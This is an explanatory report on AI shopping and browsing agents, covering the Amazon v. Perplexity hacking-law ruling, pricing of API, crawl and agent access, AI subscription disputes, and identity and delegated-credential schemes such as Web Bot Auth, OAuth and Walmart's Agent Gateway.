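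Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the CFAA and California's similar Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argued that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick." Perplexity responded publicly that Amazon did not believe in people's "right to hire labor," according to Payments Dive, and treated its Assistant as a form of that labor.

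On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorization, and relied on *Power Ventures*, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

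At the June 11 hearing, one appeal judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. On August 4, the three judges unanimously threw out the order.

### Who "accesses" Amazon

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, to win under the CFAA Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, did so without authorization or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The Ninth Circuit needed to address only the first element, because it concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

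The ruling depends on the path that information takes. When a customer asks Comet to find a coffee machine on Amazon:

1. The browser on her own computer requests a page, and Amazon's server sends it to that browser.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers choose the next step, such as opening the second result, and send the instruction back to her computer.
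4. The Assistant carries out the step in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

The court first found that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Everything that reached Amazon came from the customer's browser.

The court then asked whether Perplexity was using the Assistant as a tool to access Amazon's system. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they held that the customer entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter it merely by receiving screenshots and returning instructions.

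The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read this as meaning a person, which excluded the Assistant itself. The judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

*Power Ventures* did not change the result. According to Ropes & Gray, the Ninth Circuit explained that in the earlier case it had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and had focused on whether that access was authorized. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges thought Comet was closer to the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but neither developer's servers contacted the platform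 directly.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favor of the accused. Under Amazon's theory, customers who used Comet might be guilty of helping Perplexity break in.

An injunction also requires a risk of serious harm. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the court found this argument weak and abstract. Amazon's security concerns did not convince the judges either. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

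Amazon asked the court to reconsider. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the judges had not deferred to the trial court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The court declined on September 10.

### Is the customer really the one doing it?

Amazon's best argument is that Perplexity makes the choices. The customer types one sentence, and Perplexity's servers may then choose forty clicks, including clicks inside a private account. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to the autofill feature that enters a saved address, but autofill doesn't decide what to buy. It would also be odd for the law to treat two agents differently when they send Amazon the same requests, just because one developer's browser runs on a laptop and another's runs in a data center.

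Perplexity's strongest reply is that advising a user on what to click does not count as "access" to a website. If it did, a friend who talked the user through a purchase over the phone would be accessing the site too. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity, explained the technical path to the judges, and EFF says they wrote that its explanation described the system most clearly. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* warns that Amazon's reading could also criminalize the work of journalists and researchers who use automated tools, sometimes inside accounts that volunteers have opened to them.

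The comparison to a friend on the phone is imperfect, since Perplexity also wrote the software that does the clicking. The federal part of the ruling is still persuasive, because people should have fair warning of what a criminal statute forbids, and a shopper could not tell from a 1986 hacking law that she needs the shop's permission to use a new kind of browser.

The court's ruling on California law is easier to question. The state's definition of access also covers instructing a computer or causing input to it, which sounds much like what Perplexity's servers do. The court acknowledged that this definition was broader, but held that the law still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was again the customer. It did not explain at length why Perplexity couldn't also be causing the access.

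The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a customer's permission overrides a platform's refusal, so *Power Ventures* remains the law on that question. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far, and left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing the site. No other federal appeals court had ruled on AI agents and the CFAA, and courts outside the Ninth Circuit's nine states don't have to follow the ruling.

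### Claims Amazon can still bring

The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and it did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for a tort, a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract. Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21, 2026, that relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

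To win a breach-of-contract claim, Amazon must show that Perplexity itself agreed to the terms. It might be able to show this if, for example, Perplexity's staff tested Comet with their own Amazon accounts. Amazon could also claim that Perplexity interfered with its contracts by knowingly leading customers to break them. After a year of warnings, Perplexity would struggle to deny knowing Amazon's rules, but Amazon would still have to prove that the breaches harmed it.

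Trespass to chattels looks harder for Amazon to prove. Since *Hamidi*, a California court would expect evidence of harm to the servers, and a customer's agent may open much the same pages she would have opened herself. Amazon would have a better case if agents loaded many times more pages than people do.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini also points to a federal law against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Perplexity's quick update to get around Amazon's barrier in August 2025 resembles that kind of conduct. However, Amazon put up the barrier to protect customers' accounts, and saved cards and order histories are not obviously covered by copyright.

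An older case suggests that a software supplier can still lose in court even when its customers are the ones running the software. In 2007, Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, whose program helped ticket brokers buy up seats. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether that case means Amazon should beat Perplexity under some other law. He warns that a provider may cross an "invisible line" by doing too much for its users, and that uncertainty about the line will make these cases expensive to defend.

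Amazon's amended complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. If the accusation concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon, it could revive the hacking claims, because the ruling depends on the finding that the servers never communicate with Amazon directly.

Customers may also face legal claims. If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, she is also the one who breaks its terms. A hacking claim against her would be weak while her account is open, because she is still allowed in (in the language of *Van Buren*, the gate is up). If Amazon closed her account and she sent her agent back through a new one, Amazon could argue more strongly that she knew she was not allowed in.

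### Agents that run on a company's servers

When an agent runs in the AI company's data center, as Google-Agent does, its browser contacts the platform directly, so the first step of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would go against the developer. The law firms Cooley, Ropes & Gray and Wilson Sonsini all conclude that this design carries more risk.

The developer could still argue that the customer is the one who enters, since she gave the order. A copyright case about Cablevision, which Goldman also discusses, offers some support for this. Cablevision kept its customers' television recordings on its own machines, but the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. An agent that chooses its own route through a shop does more than a record button, so a court might not extend the idea that far.

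A developer's legal risk also depends on what the agent accesses. The table gives a rough estimate of that risk under the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, assuming the customer has agreed to the visit and the platform has told the developer to stay out.

| Where the browser or fetching program runs | Public page, such as the price of rice | Page behind the customer's login |
|---|---|---|
| On the customer's computer | Low | Fairly low, after *Amazon v. Perplexity* |
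| On the developer's servers | Fairly low, after *hiQ* | High, because *Power Ventures* may apply |

OpenAI probably faces little risk under anti-hacking law when ChatGPT-User fetches a public product page that Amazon has disallowed in robots.txt, even though the request comes from OpenAI's own servers. The risk is much greater when an agent on the same servers signs in as the customer and orders the product.

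### Incentives after the ruling

Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. This makes it safer to run the agent in a browser on the customer's device, but platforms find that design the hardest to recognize. For the same grocery order, Google-Agent, which identifies itself, would carry more risk under the CFAA than an unnamed agent in the woman's own browser.

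A local agent can also identify itself by name, but the ruling offers its developer no legal protection for doing so, and a name makes the agent easier to block. Perplexity won the appeal even though, according to Ropes & Gray, it had declined Amazon's request to include the agent's name in its user-agent string.

Platforms now have more reason to invest in technical barriers, since they can't count on hacking law to keep out agents that run on customers' devices. Ropes & Gray recommends bot detection, rate limits and terms that address AI agents explicitly. The firm also points out that the CFAA protects data best when it sits behind a real barrier, such as a login. A platform that follows this advice may put more of its pages behind logins, which would inconvenience people who only want to check a price.

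Suing customers would be slow, unpopular and worth little, so a platform is more likely to threaten to close their accounts. Carrying out the threat can be expensive. Suppose the woman places 50 orders a year, 10 of them through her agent, at a supermarket with the invented amounts from the profit formula: a $4 margin on each order, $3 from advertising and impulse purchases on each human visit, and $0.20 in extra costs for each agent order. The supermarket makes $318 a year from her, $32 less than if she did all the shopping herself. If it closes her account and she goes elsewhere, it loses the whole $318.

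A warning is much cheaper. Constantin reports that when Amazon blocked Muse, customers saw a pop-up citing Amazon's ban on unauthorized agents. Some will go back to shopping by hand, and the rest can no longer say they didn't know the rule. Amazon showed the message to its customers, who have a contract with it, rather than to Meta, which may not.

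## Prices for APIs, crawling and agent use

A platform can charge agents for access instead of admitting them for free or blocking them. In the earlier example, a supermarket with a lot of advertising lost $1.10 on each agent order. If the agent's developer paid the supermarket $1.10 per order, it would do as well as if it blocked the agent, and the woman could keep sending her agent. But somebody has to be willing to pay that price, and the platform has to decide what to charge for.

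### What to charge for

Suppose agents visit the supermarket 100 times, each visit takes 40 requests, and five of the visits each end in an $80 order. The supermarket could collect the same $8 by charging 0.2 cents per request, $1.60 per completed order, or a 2% commission.

If only two of the visits end in an order, the supermarket still gets $8 by charging per request, and the developer pays $4 for each order instead of $1.60. With a fee per order or a commission, the supermarket gets $3.20 for serving the same traffic.

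| Price | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|
| Per request | The developer or user pays for failed and repeated requests |
| Per seat (a fixed fee for each user) | The platform bears the cost of heavy use, and the customer pays for seats that stand idle |
| Per completed action | The platform serves unsuccessful visits for nothing |
| Commission on a sale | The platform also earns little on small orders, which may cost as much to serve as large ones |
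| Per crawl | The crawler's operator pays before knowing whether a page is useful, and the site earns no more if the page is used in a thousand answers |

Charging per request encourages developers to build efficient agents, but gives the platform little reason to fix a confusing API. Charging per completed action motivates the platform to fix the API, but gives developers little reason to limit their agents' requests. It can also lead to arguments over what counts as completed, for instance when a customer returns half of her groceries.

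### Why agents strain flat prices

A flat subscription works because most people use much less than they could. Suppose a service charges $15 a month, expects each customer to make 30 requests a day, and spends one cent on each request. A typical customer costs it $9 a month, which leaves $6. A customer whose agent makes 600 requests a day costs it $180, so the service loses $165.

One such customer cancels out the profit from 27 ordinary ones, and the plan loses money once about 3.5% of customers use agents this way. Raising the price for everyone works badly because it drives away the wrong customers. If one customer in ten runs such an agent, the average cost per customer is $26.10. A price above that would drive away many of the customers who cost only $9, while the agent users would stay because they were still getting a bargain, so the average cost would rise again.

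The service could instead include 900 requests a month and charge one cent for each additional one. The agent user would pay $186, leaving the service with the same $6 profit, and ordinary customers would notice no change. But if an agent got stuck in a loop over a weekend, its user would have to pay for the extra requests. Large companies have trouble predicting these bills too. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that by May, ServiceNow and Uber had spent their entire annual budgets for AI tokens, the small units of text that models process.

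All of this assumes that a request costs a cent. Looking up a calendar entry may cost far less, so a flat price can cover many lookups. Flat pricing is much harder for AI companies because they have to run a model for every request.

### AI subscriptions and outside agents

In 2026, AI companies had to decide whether to let subscribers use their plans with other developers' agents. The dispute was mostly about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer but needs an AI model, and many people connected it to a monthly plan instead of paying API prices.

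In February, Google disabled the accounts of people who had connected OpenClaw through their login for Antigravity, its coding tool. Some were paying $250 a month, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Google then announced in a forum thread, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, that it was lifting the bans automatically, but kept the rule against using outside tools with an Antigravity login.

On April 4, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their Claude plans with OpenClaw and made them pay for that use separately. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), an OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of model time at API prices, while a Max plan cost $200 a month. That seems to be an extreme case, but an agent that runs continuously can use far more than a developer who works only during the day.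 Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts the average cost of its own coding agent, Claude Code, at about $13 per developer per active day among business customers.

Cost explains why Anthropic wanted a limit, but it explains less well why the limit depended on who had made the agent. Claude Code can also work for hours by itself, and it stayed in the plans. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the subscriptions weren't built for how people used these tools. They may both be right, since Anthropic can afford to sell model time cheaply if this attracts people to its own products, but gains much less if they use that time in someone else's.

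OpenAI made the opposite choice on May 2 and let ChatGPT subscribers use their plans in OpenClaw. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* estimates that $23 a month, including a hosting service, bought usage that would have cost hundreds of dollars through the API. OpenClaw had 3.2 million users who might become subscribers. Anthropic needed them less because, as Axios reports, it was already the top choice of the coders who use agents most and was short of computing capacity. Amazon and Walmart split in a similar way, and the company with more to gain from new customers admitted the agent.

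Anthropic's policy kept changing. In May, it announced a separate monthly credit for outside agents and other automated use, worth $20 on the Pro plan and $100 on the cheaper Max plan, according to VentureBeat. On June 15 it paused that change, and Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* stated that outside apps still drew on subscription limits. Yet Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reported in July that Pi, another outside coding agent, warned its users that Anthropic would bill them per token. Anthropic also forbids other developers from offering a Claude login in their products or sending requests through their users' plans. A subscriber who relies on an outside agent every day is therefore taking a risk.

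In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its more expensive plans. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 for individual subscribers, and unused credits expire each month. Subscribers can spend the credits on agents that connect with an API key, which identifies the account and lets Anthropic charge by the token. The credits give people a reason to move their agents from a subscription login to the API, which Anthropic built for software.

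Other AI subscriptions are moving toward metering. GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells the coding assistant Copilot, used to measure Copilot use by counting requests, so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount (GitHub, 2026). Since June 1, Copilot's $10 plan has included $10 worth of tokens at API prices. Some users complained that they had used up a month's allowance in less than a day.

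According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, ChatGPT and the company's coding agent Codex will also share one allowance, measured in tokens, from December 2026, though quick chats won't count toward it. Keverenge (2026) notes in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the allowance's size. When usage is measured in tokens, an AI company has less reason to care who made an agent, because an agent that uses ten times as many tokens will exhaust its allowance ten times as fast.

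### Seats and data in business software

Agents can also reduce a software company's income by needing fewer paid accounts than the employees whose work they take over. Suppose 50 employees each need a $20 monthly account for a customer database, so their employer pays $1,000 a month. If an agent with one account takes over the work of 40 of them, the employer needs only 11 accounts and pays $220. If the software company charged two cents per agent action, it would have to bill for 39,000 actions a month to make up the $780 difference.

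A platform might also restrict the data that outside agents need. Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, did this in May 2025. It banned bulk exports through its API and limited new commercial apps from outside its Marketplace to one request per minute for a channel's history, with up to 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying a million messages takes 46 days. Apps that customers built for themselves could still make 50 requests per minute, with up to 1,000 messages each, enough to copy a million in 20 minutes.

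Slack's new limits on fetching messages were a problem for companies like Glean, whose workplace search product keeps its own index of customers' messages. Slack said it was protecting customers' data, and keeping a full copy of a company's messages on another firm's servers is a security risk. Server load is a much weaker explanation, because customers' own apps could fetch messages thousands of times faster. The limits also helped Salesforce, which sells AI agents that can use the same messages.

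In October 2025, Slack announced a search API that lets partners' agents look up relevant messages without copying the whole archive. The API addresses the security risk more precisely than a limit of 15 messages a minute, although Slack still decides which companies become partners.

### Recovering costs or keeping agents out

A high enough price can have the same effect as Slack's limit. In the supermarket example, a fee of 20 cents per order would cover the cost of traffic, fraud and filtering, and $1.10 would also make up for lost advertising and impulse purchases. At $10, hardly anyone would pay, so the supermarket would in effect be blocking agents while claiming to admit them.

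Pattison and colleagues argue that a platform's restrictions should address concrete harms by the least restrictive means. A fee that covers traffic costs fits that principle well. Lost advertising is harder to justify as a harm, since a customer who shops without an agent can also ignore the advertisements. But that advertising may pay for a free service or low prices, and if agents shop without viewing it, somebody has to replace the money. Banks and financial apps have had a similar argument over fees for customers' data.

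Platforms rarely publish what a request costs them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a price is meant to block access. Two clues are whether anyone could pay it and how much time developers had to adapt.

On July 1, 2023, Reddit began charging independent apps 24 cents per 1,000 API requests. These apps had long shown Reddit's posts for free and without its advertisements. Christian Selig, who made Apollo, a popular iPhone app for reading Reddit, calculated that its seven billion requests a month would cost about $20 million a year, or roughly $2.50 per user per month. A subscription could have covered that, but Selig had only about a month between learning the price and having to pay it, and many customers had already paid for a year. Apollo closed on June 30. A few other apps, including Relay and Narwhal, survived by charging subscriptions, so it was possible to pay the price, but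 the short notice made it much more damaging than it had to be.

Reddit later found much larger buyers, and the policy that closed Apollo became part of a business selling data to AI companies. Before it went public in 2024, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million, and it made deals with Google and OpenAI that year. In 2025, it sued Anthropic and Perplexity, accusing them of taking its data without permission.

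X, then still called Twitter, made its intention to exclude some apps much clearer. In January 2023 it banned apps that competed with its own, and it soon ended most free access to its API. By that summer, developers could pay $100 a month to read 10,000 posts or $5,000 to read a million, with no plan in between. A researcher who needed 20,000 posts therefore paid 25 cents per post, compared with one cent for a researcher who needed 10,000. A price meant only to recover costs would be unlikely to rise so sharply. X doubled the price of the cheaper plan to $200 in 2024 and began testing pay-per-use pricing in October 2025, which would remove the jump.

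A high price keeps agents out only if they have no other way to access the platform. On many platforms, they can instead use the pages made for people without paying.

### Paying for each crawl

Cloudflare introduced a system in July 2025 for charging crawlers by the page. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes the process. Suppose a recipe site charges one cent per page:

1. A registered crawler requests a recipe and signs the request cryptographically, so that nobody else can run up charges in its name.
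2. Cloudflare checks whether the site wants to admit this crawler for free, charge it, or block it. If the site charges, Cloudflare replies with the price and the code 402, "Payment Required", which the web has had for decades but rarely used.
3. The crawler either gives up or repeats its request with an agreement to pay one cent.
4. Cloudflare sends the page and records the charge. It later bills the crawler's operator and pays the site.

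A crawler can also state in its first request the most it will pay. If it offers two cents for a one-cent page, it pays one cent and gets the page immediately. If its operator has no billing arrangement with Cloudflare, the crawler gets only the price and is effectively blocked. In December 2025, Cloudflare added a list of charging sites, so crawlers no longer have to find them by trial and error. It also required crawlers to sign the price they offer, to prevent tampering (Cloudflare, 2025).

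EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* lists Condé Nast, TIME and the Associated Press among the early adopters. It is much less clear how many AI companies have paid. Cloudflare's announcements give no revenue figures, so there is no good evidence yet that pay-per-crawl earns publishers much.

A year after launching per-crawl pricing, Cloudflare began changing it into an approach called Pay Per Use. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling a crude measure of value because an AI company might cite a page in thousands of answers after a single crawl. At one cent per crawl, a recipe crawled once and used in 5,000 answers would earn one cent. Under Pay Per Use, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its results, while You.com is trying a system that lets agents buy individual pieces of premium content. Conroy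 describes the new approach as an experiment.

Payment per use is fairer to the author of a popular recipe, but publishers take on more risk. They earn nothing from pages that a crawler fetches and nobody sees, and they have to trust the AI company to count its answers honestly, whereas Cloudflare can count crawls itself. Paying per crawl also discourages waste. Cloudflare estimates that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots fetches pages that haven't changed, and an operator that paid for every fetch would have a reason to stop fetching them again.

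Large publishers can negotiate licenses instead. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements between publishers and AI platforms in a year, according to IT Brief New Zealand. AI platforms are unlikely to negotiate with a small recipe site, so it has more to gain from an automatic system.

Shops have less reason to use either system. If the supermarket charged an agent a cent to see the price of rice, the agent might compare only four other shops, and the supermarket could lose an $80 order.

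### When shops pay for customers

A shop may even pay the AI company. OpenAI tried to build a business on this with Instant Checkout, launched on September 29, 2025. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, reports that merchants would pay OpenAI a "small fee" on each purchase. A shopper could ask ChatGPT for hiking boots, press "Buy" under a suggestion, and confirm the order without leaving the conversation. Etsy's sellers were the first to join, and OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants would follow.

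In January 2026, the fee for Shopify merchants on sales through ChatGPT was reportedly 4%, or $3.20 on an $80 order. A supermarket with a $4 margin on that order would keep 80 cents of it, while a jewelry shop with a 50% margin would keep $36.80 of its $40. A commission like this could therefore be a bargain for one merchant and ruinous for another, even if ChatGPT brought both the same number of new customers.

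OpenAI said that the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT recommended. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. A merchant that refused to pay the fee could therefore lose a sale to one that paid it.

On March 3, 2026, Shopify's president said that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Walmart had joined Instant Checkout about a month after its launch. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that purchases completed inside ChatGPT had a third of the conversion rate of those that sent the shopper to Walmart's website. The comparison wasn't an experiment, and the products or shoppers may have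 differed, but it gave Walmart little reason to pay for sales made inside ChatGPT.

OpenAI gave up the original plan that month. It said the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. It said it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Walmart replaced its Instant Checkout with an app inside ChatGPT that uses its own shopping assistant, Sparky. Grocery Dive reports that customers can link their Walmart accounts there, use their loyalty benefits and pay Walmart. Target, Best Buy, Home Depot and others also connected their product information to ChatGPT. Gap, however, was just starting to try checkout inside an AI chat.

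The retreat made OpenAI's fee harder to collect. A company that handles the payment can easily deduct a commission, but if the shopper pays in the merchant's own checkout, the company has to rely on the merchant to report the sale or find some way to track it. Walmart also got back much of what it stood to lose by being cut off from its customers, including the customer's account and the last chance to suggest another purchase.

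Shops may still pay AI companies for customers despite the failure of Instant Checkout. OpenAI now sells advertisements in ChatGPT, and even Amazon, which keeps OpenAI's programs off its site, has bought some. Merchants owed the Instant Checkout fee only when they made a sale, whereas advertisers usually pay for views or clicks even if nobody buys anything.

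## Identified agents and limited credentials

To charge an agent or admit it on conditions, a supermarket has to know which agent sent a request, which customer the agent acts for, and what that customer has allowed it to do. One piece of evidence rarely covers all three. The woman's login cookie, for instance, shows whose account is in use, but not which agent is using it or that she set an $80 limit.

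### Signing requests

Web Bot Auth is a method for proving which agent or crawler sent a request. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google drafted it, and the IETF has a working group on it. It uses an existing internet standard for signing web requests, and works like this:

1. The agent's developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key on its own website.
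2. When the agent visits the supermarket, its software uses the private key to sign the supermarket's domain name, the time and an expiry time. It attaches the signature to the request, along with the place where the public key can be found.
3. The supermarket, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature. If an agent visited a dishonest shop, the shop couldn't reuse the agent's signature at the supermarket, because the signature covers the shop's own domain name. The expiry time limits how long anyone could replay the signature at the dishonest shop.

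ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud business added Web Bot Auth to a browser it rents to agent developers, so their agents would face fewer CAPTCHAs. Meanwhile, Amazon's retail business was preparing to sue Perplexity over an agent that didn't identify itself.

A signature doesn't show that an agent is well behaved. A ticket scalper can publish a key too, and its signatures will be just as valid as OpenAI's. The supermarket still has to decide which developers it trusts, or rely on somebody else's list.

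Signing is also easier for agents that run on the developer's servers. If millions of people install an agent on their own computers and every copy contains the same private key, somebody will extract it. The developer could give each copy its own key, or have its servers sign each request, but both take extra work.

### Consent and the delegated credential

To find out whom an agent acts for, a platform can use OAuth, the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons. Version 2.0 dates from 2012, and MCP's rules for connecting to private accounts build on it. If the supermarket supported OAuth, the woman would connect her agent once:

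1. The agent's app sends her to the supermarket's own login page, with the app's name and a list of the permissions it wants.
2. She signs in there and sees the list, which might include reading her cart and placing orders.
3. If she agrees, the supermarket sends her back to the app with a code that works once.
4. The app exchanges the code for an access token, the delegated credential, and attaches it to each later request.

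The agent never receives her password, which might also open her accounts at other shops if she has reused it. A login cookie is somewhat safer than a password, since it works at one site and eventually expires.

The supermarket now has a record that someone signed in to the account and approved this agent. That person might be the account holder's teenage son or a thief with her password. OAuth passes on the result of the login, so the evidence of consent is only as reliable as the login.

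A thief could also steal the token, and ordinary access tokens work for anyone who holds them. A newer extension ties a token to a key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. Even without this extension, a stolen token does less damage than a stolen password, because it carries only the permissions she approved.

### Scopes, limits, expiry and revocation

The simplest scopes are short labels such as "read cart" or "place orders". They can't express "place orders up to $80 a week". A 2023 extension to OAuth, called Rich Authorization Requests, lets an app ask for more detailed permissions. The supermarket could define one like this:

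```
{"type": "grocery_order",
 "actions": ["read_cart", "place_order"],
 "limit": {"amount": "80.00", "currency": "USD", "period": "week"}}
```

The supermarket's server checks these conditions whenever the agent sends an order.

The period in the last line is easy to overlook, but it determines how much money is at risk:

largest possible loss = limit per period × number of periods before the customer notices

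Suppose an agent with a limit of $100 per order goes wrong and places one order a day. If the woman checks her account once a week, she could lose $700. With a limit of $100 per month, she would lose $100.

Expiry protects customers who forget about an agent. An access token often lasts an hour or less, after which the app asks for a new one, and the platform can require the customer to approve the connection again after, say, 90 days. The customer can also revoke one agent's access without changing her password or logging out her phone. Revocation may not take effect immediately, because some servers check a token's signature without looking up whether the customer has revoked it. An agent with a one-hour token might therefore keep its access for up to an hour.

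The table compares a delegated credential with the two older ways of giving an agent access to an account.

| | Password | Logged-in session | Delegated credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent the platform sees | None, unless the agent identifies itself | None, unless the agent identifies itself | The app the customer connected |
| What the agent can do | Whatever the customer can | The same, except where the site asks for the password again | The approved actions, within any limits |
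| How access ends | The customer changes the password | The customer logs out or the session expires | The credential expires or the customer revokes it |
| Record of purchases | Mixed with the customer's own | Mixed with the customer's own | Can be separate |

### A purchase through Walmart's Agent Gateway

Walmart's channel combines most of these pieces. KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* reports that Meta's Muse was the first agent to use it. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reports that Walmart announced the service on November 24. Suppose the woman shops at Walmart and asks Muse for rice, coffee, milk and her usual bread.

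Muse connects to the Agent Gateway through MCP. According to Rijo (2026), *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, Walmart automatically creates an Agent Profile the first time an agent connects. The woman signs in to her Walmart account to authorize and link the profile. If she also used Claude Duet, an agent Anthropic has previewed, and Walmart admitted it, Duet would get its own profile.

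**Setting limits.** She has to approve every purchase unless she sets a budget. Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples, but Rijo points out that it doesn't say whether the limit is per order, per day or per month. By the calculation above, the difference could be large.

Muse sends the shopper's request to Walmart, which returns matching products and helps build the cart, according to *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart* (Сизов, 2026). Muse doesn't get her shopping history. *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) reports that if she usually buys sourdough, Walmart finds it for her without showing Muse what else she has bought.

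When Muse places an order, Walmart charges a payment method in the customer's account. Muse never receives the card number, and Walmart's terms forbid agents to change the payment method.

**Checking and disconnecting.** The order appears under Muse's profile, apart from her own purchases, and she can turn the profile off at any time.

Walmart compares all this to adding a cardholder to a credit card. That is fair as far as spending goes, but a cardholder can browse everything in any shop, while Muse sees only the products Walmart returns. Manic (2026) notes in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks those products. In the experiments with mock shops, a product's position strongly affected whether a model chose it, so the ranking could matter more than anything the woman tells Muse about brands. An agent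 using the ordinary website could at least sort the rice by price and look at later pages of results.

Withholding the shopping history keeps records of years of purchases, including medicines and baby clothes, from Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. But it also keeps them from Muse, which might use them to check Walmart's suggestions. Without them, Muse may be unable to detect that the "usual" coffee has become 30% more expensive since last spring. Over time, though, Muse can build its own history from the orders it places.

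Linked accounts could help Walmart recover some of the impulse purchases that a retailer loses when an agent does the shopping. Walmart (2026) said in January that customers who linked their accounts to Google's Gemini would get suggestions for complementary products based on their past online and in-store purchases. It also said it would combine an order from Gemini with whatever was already in the customer's cart.

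Some of Walmart's rules are much easier to enforce than others. It can stop agents from changing a payment method by not offering a request that does so. But its terms also include the rule that agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends," and Walmart can't see what the shopper intends because she told Muse in a conversation on Meta's servers. Walmart can only act afterwards, by blocking an agent that has caused complaints.

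Walmart also decides which agents can connect. The Gateway began as an invitation-only beta, and Walmart plans to open it to more developers. For now, a customer whose agent comes from a small company may be unable to connect it, which would make the right to set a spending limit useless to them.

### Credentials that work across platforms

Walmart's profiles work only at Walmart. The woman would have to connect Muse again at her pharmacy, her bank and every other shop, and each of them would need its own arrangement with Meta. South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues proposed a more general solution in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in, with three linked tokens:

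- A **user token** from a service that has verified the person, such as an email provider or a bank.
- An **agent token** that identifies the agent and can describe its developer, abilities and known limitations.
- A **delegation token** that refers to the other two and lists what this user allows this agent to do, and until when.

A pharmacy that had never dealt with the agent could check that the three tokens belong together. It would learn which agent had arrived, for whom, and with what permission. If something went wrong, the delegation token would also be evidence of what the user had approved.

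People usually give agents instructions in ordinary language, which is a poor basis for access control because two programs may interpret the same sentence differently. South and colleagues suggest using AI to translate these instructions into structured rules that the user can review and ordinary software can enforce. The woman's "keep the total under $80" is easy to translate, but "switch to cheaper brands if necessary" is harder because a server can't easily tell when a switch was necessary. The instructions that are hard to translate are often the ones she cares about, so good rules can keep the agent within limits without ensuring that it does the errand well.

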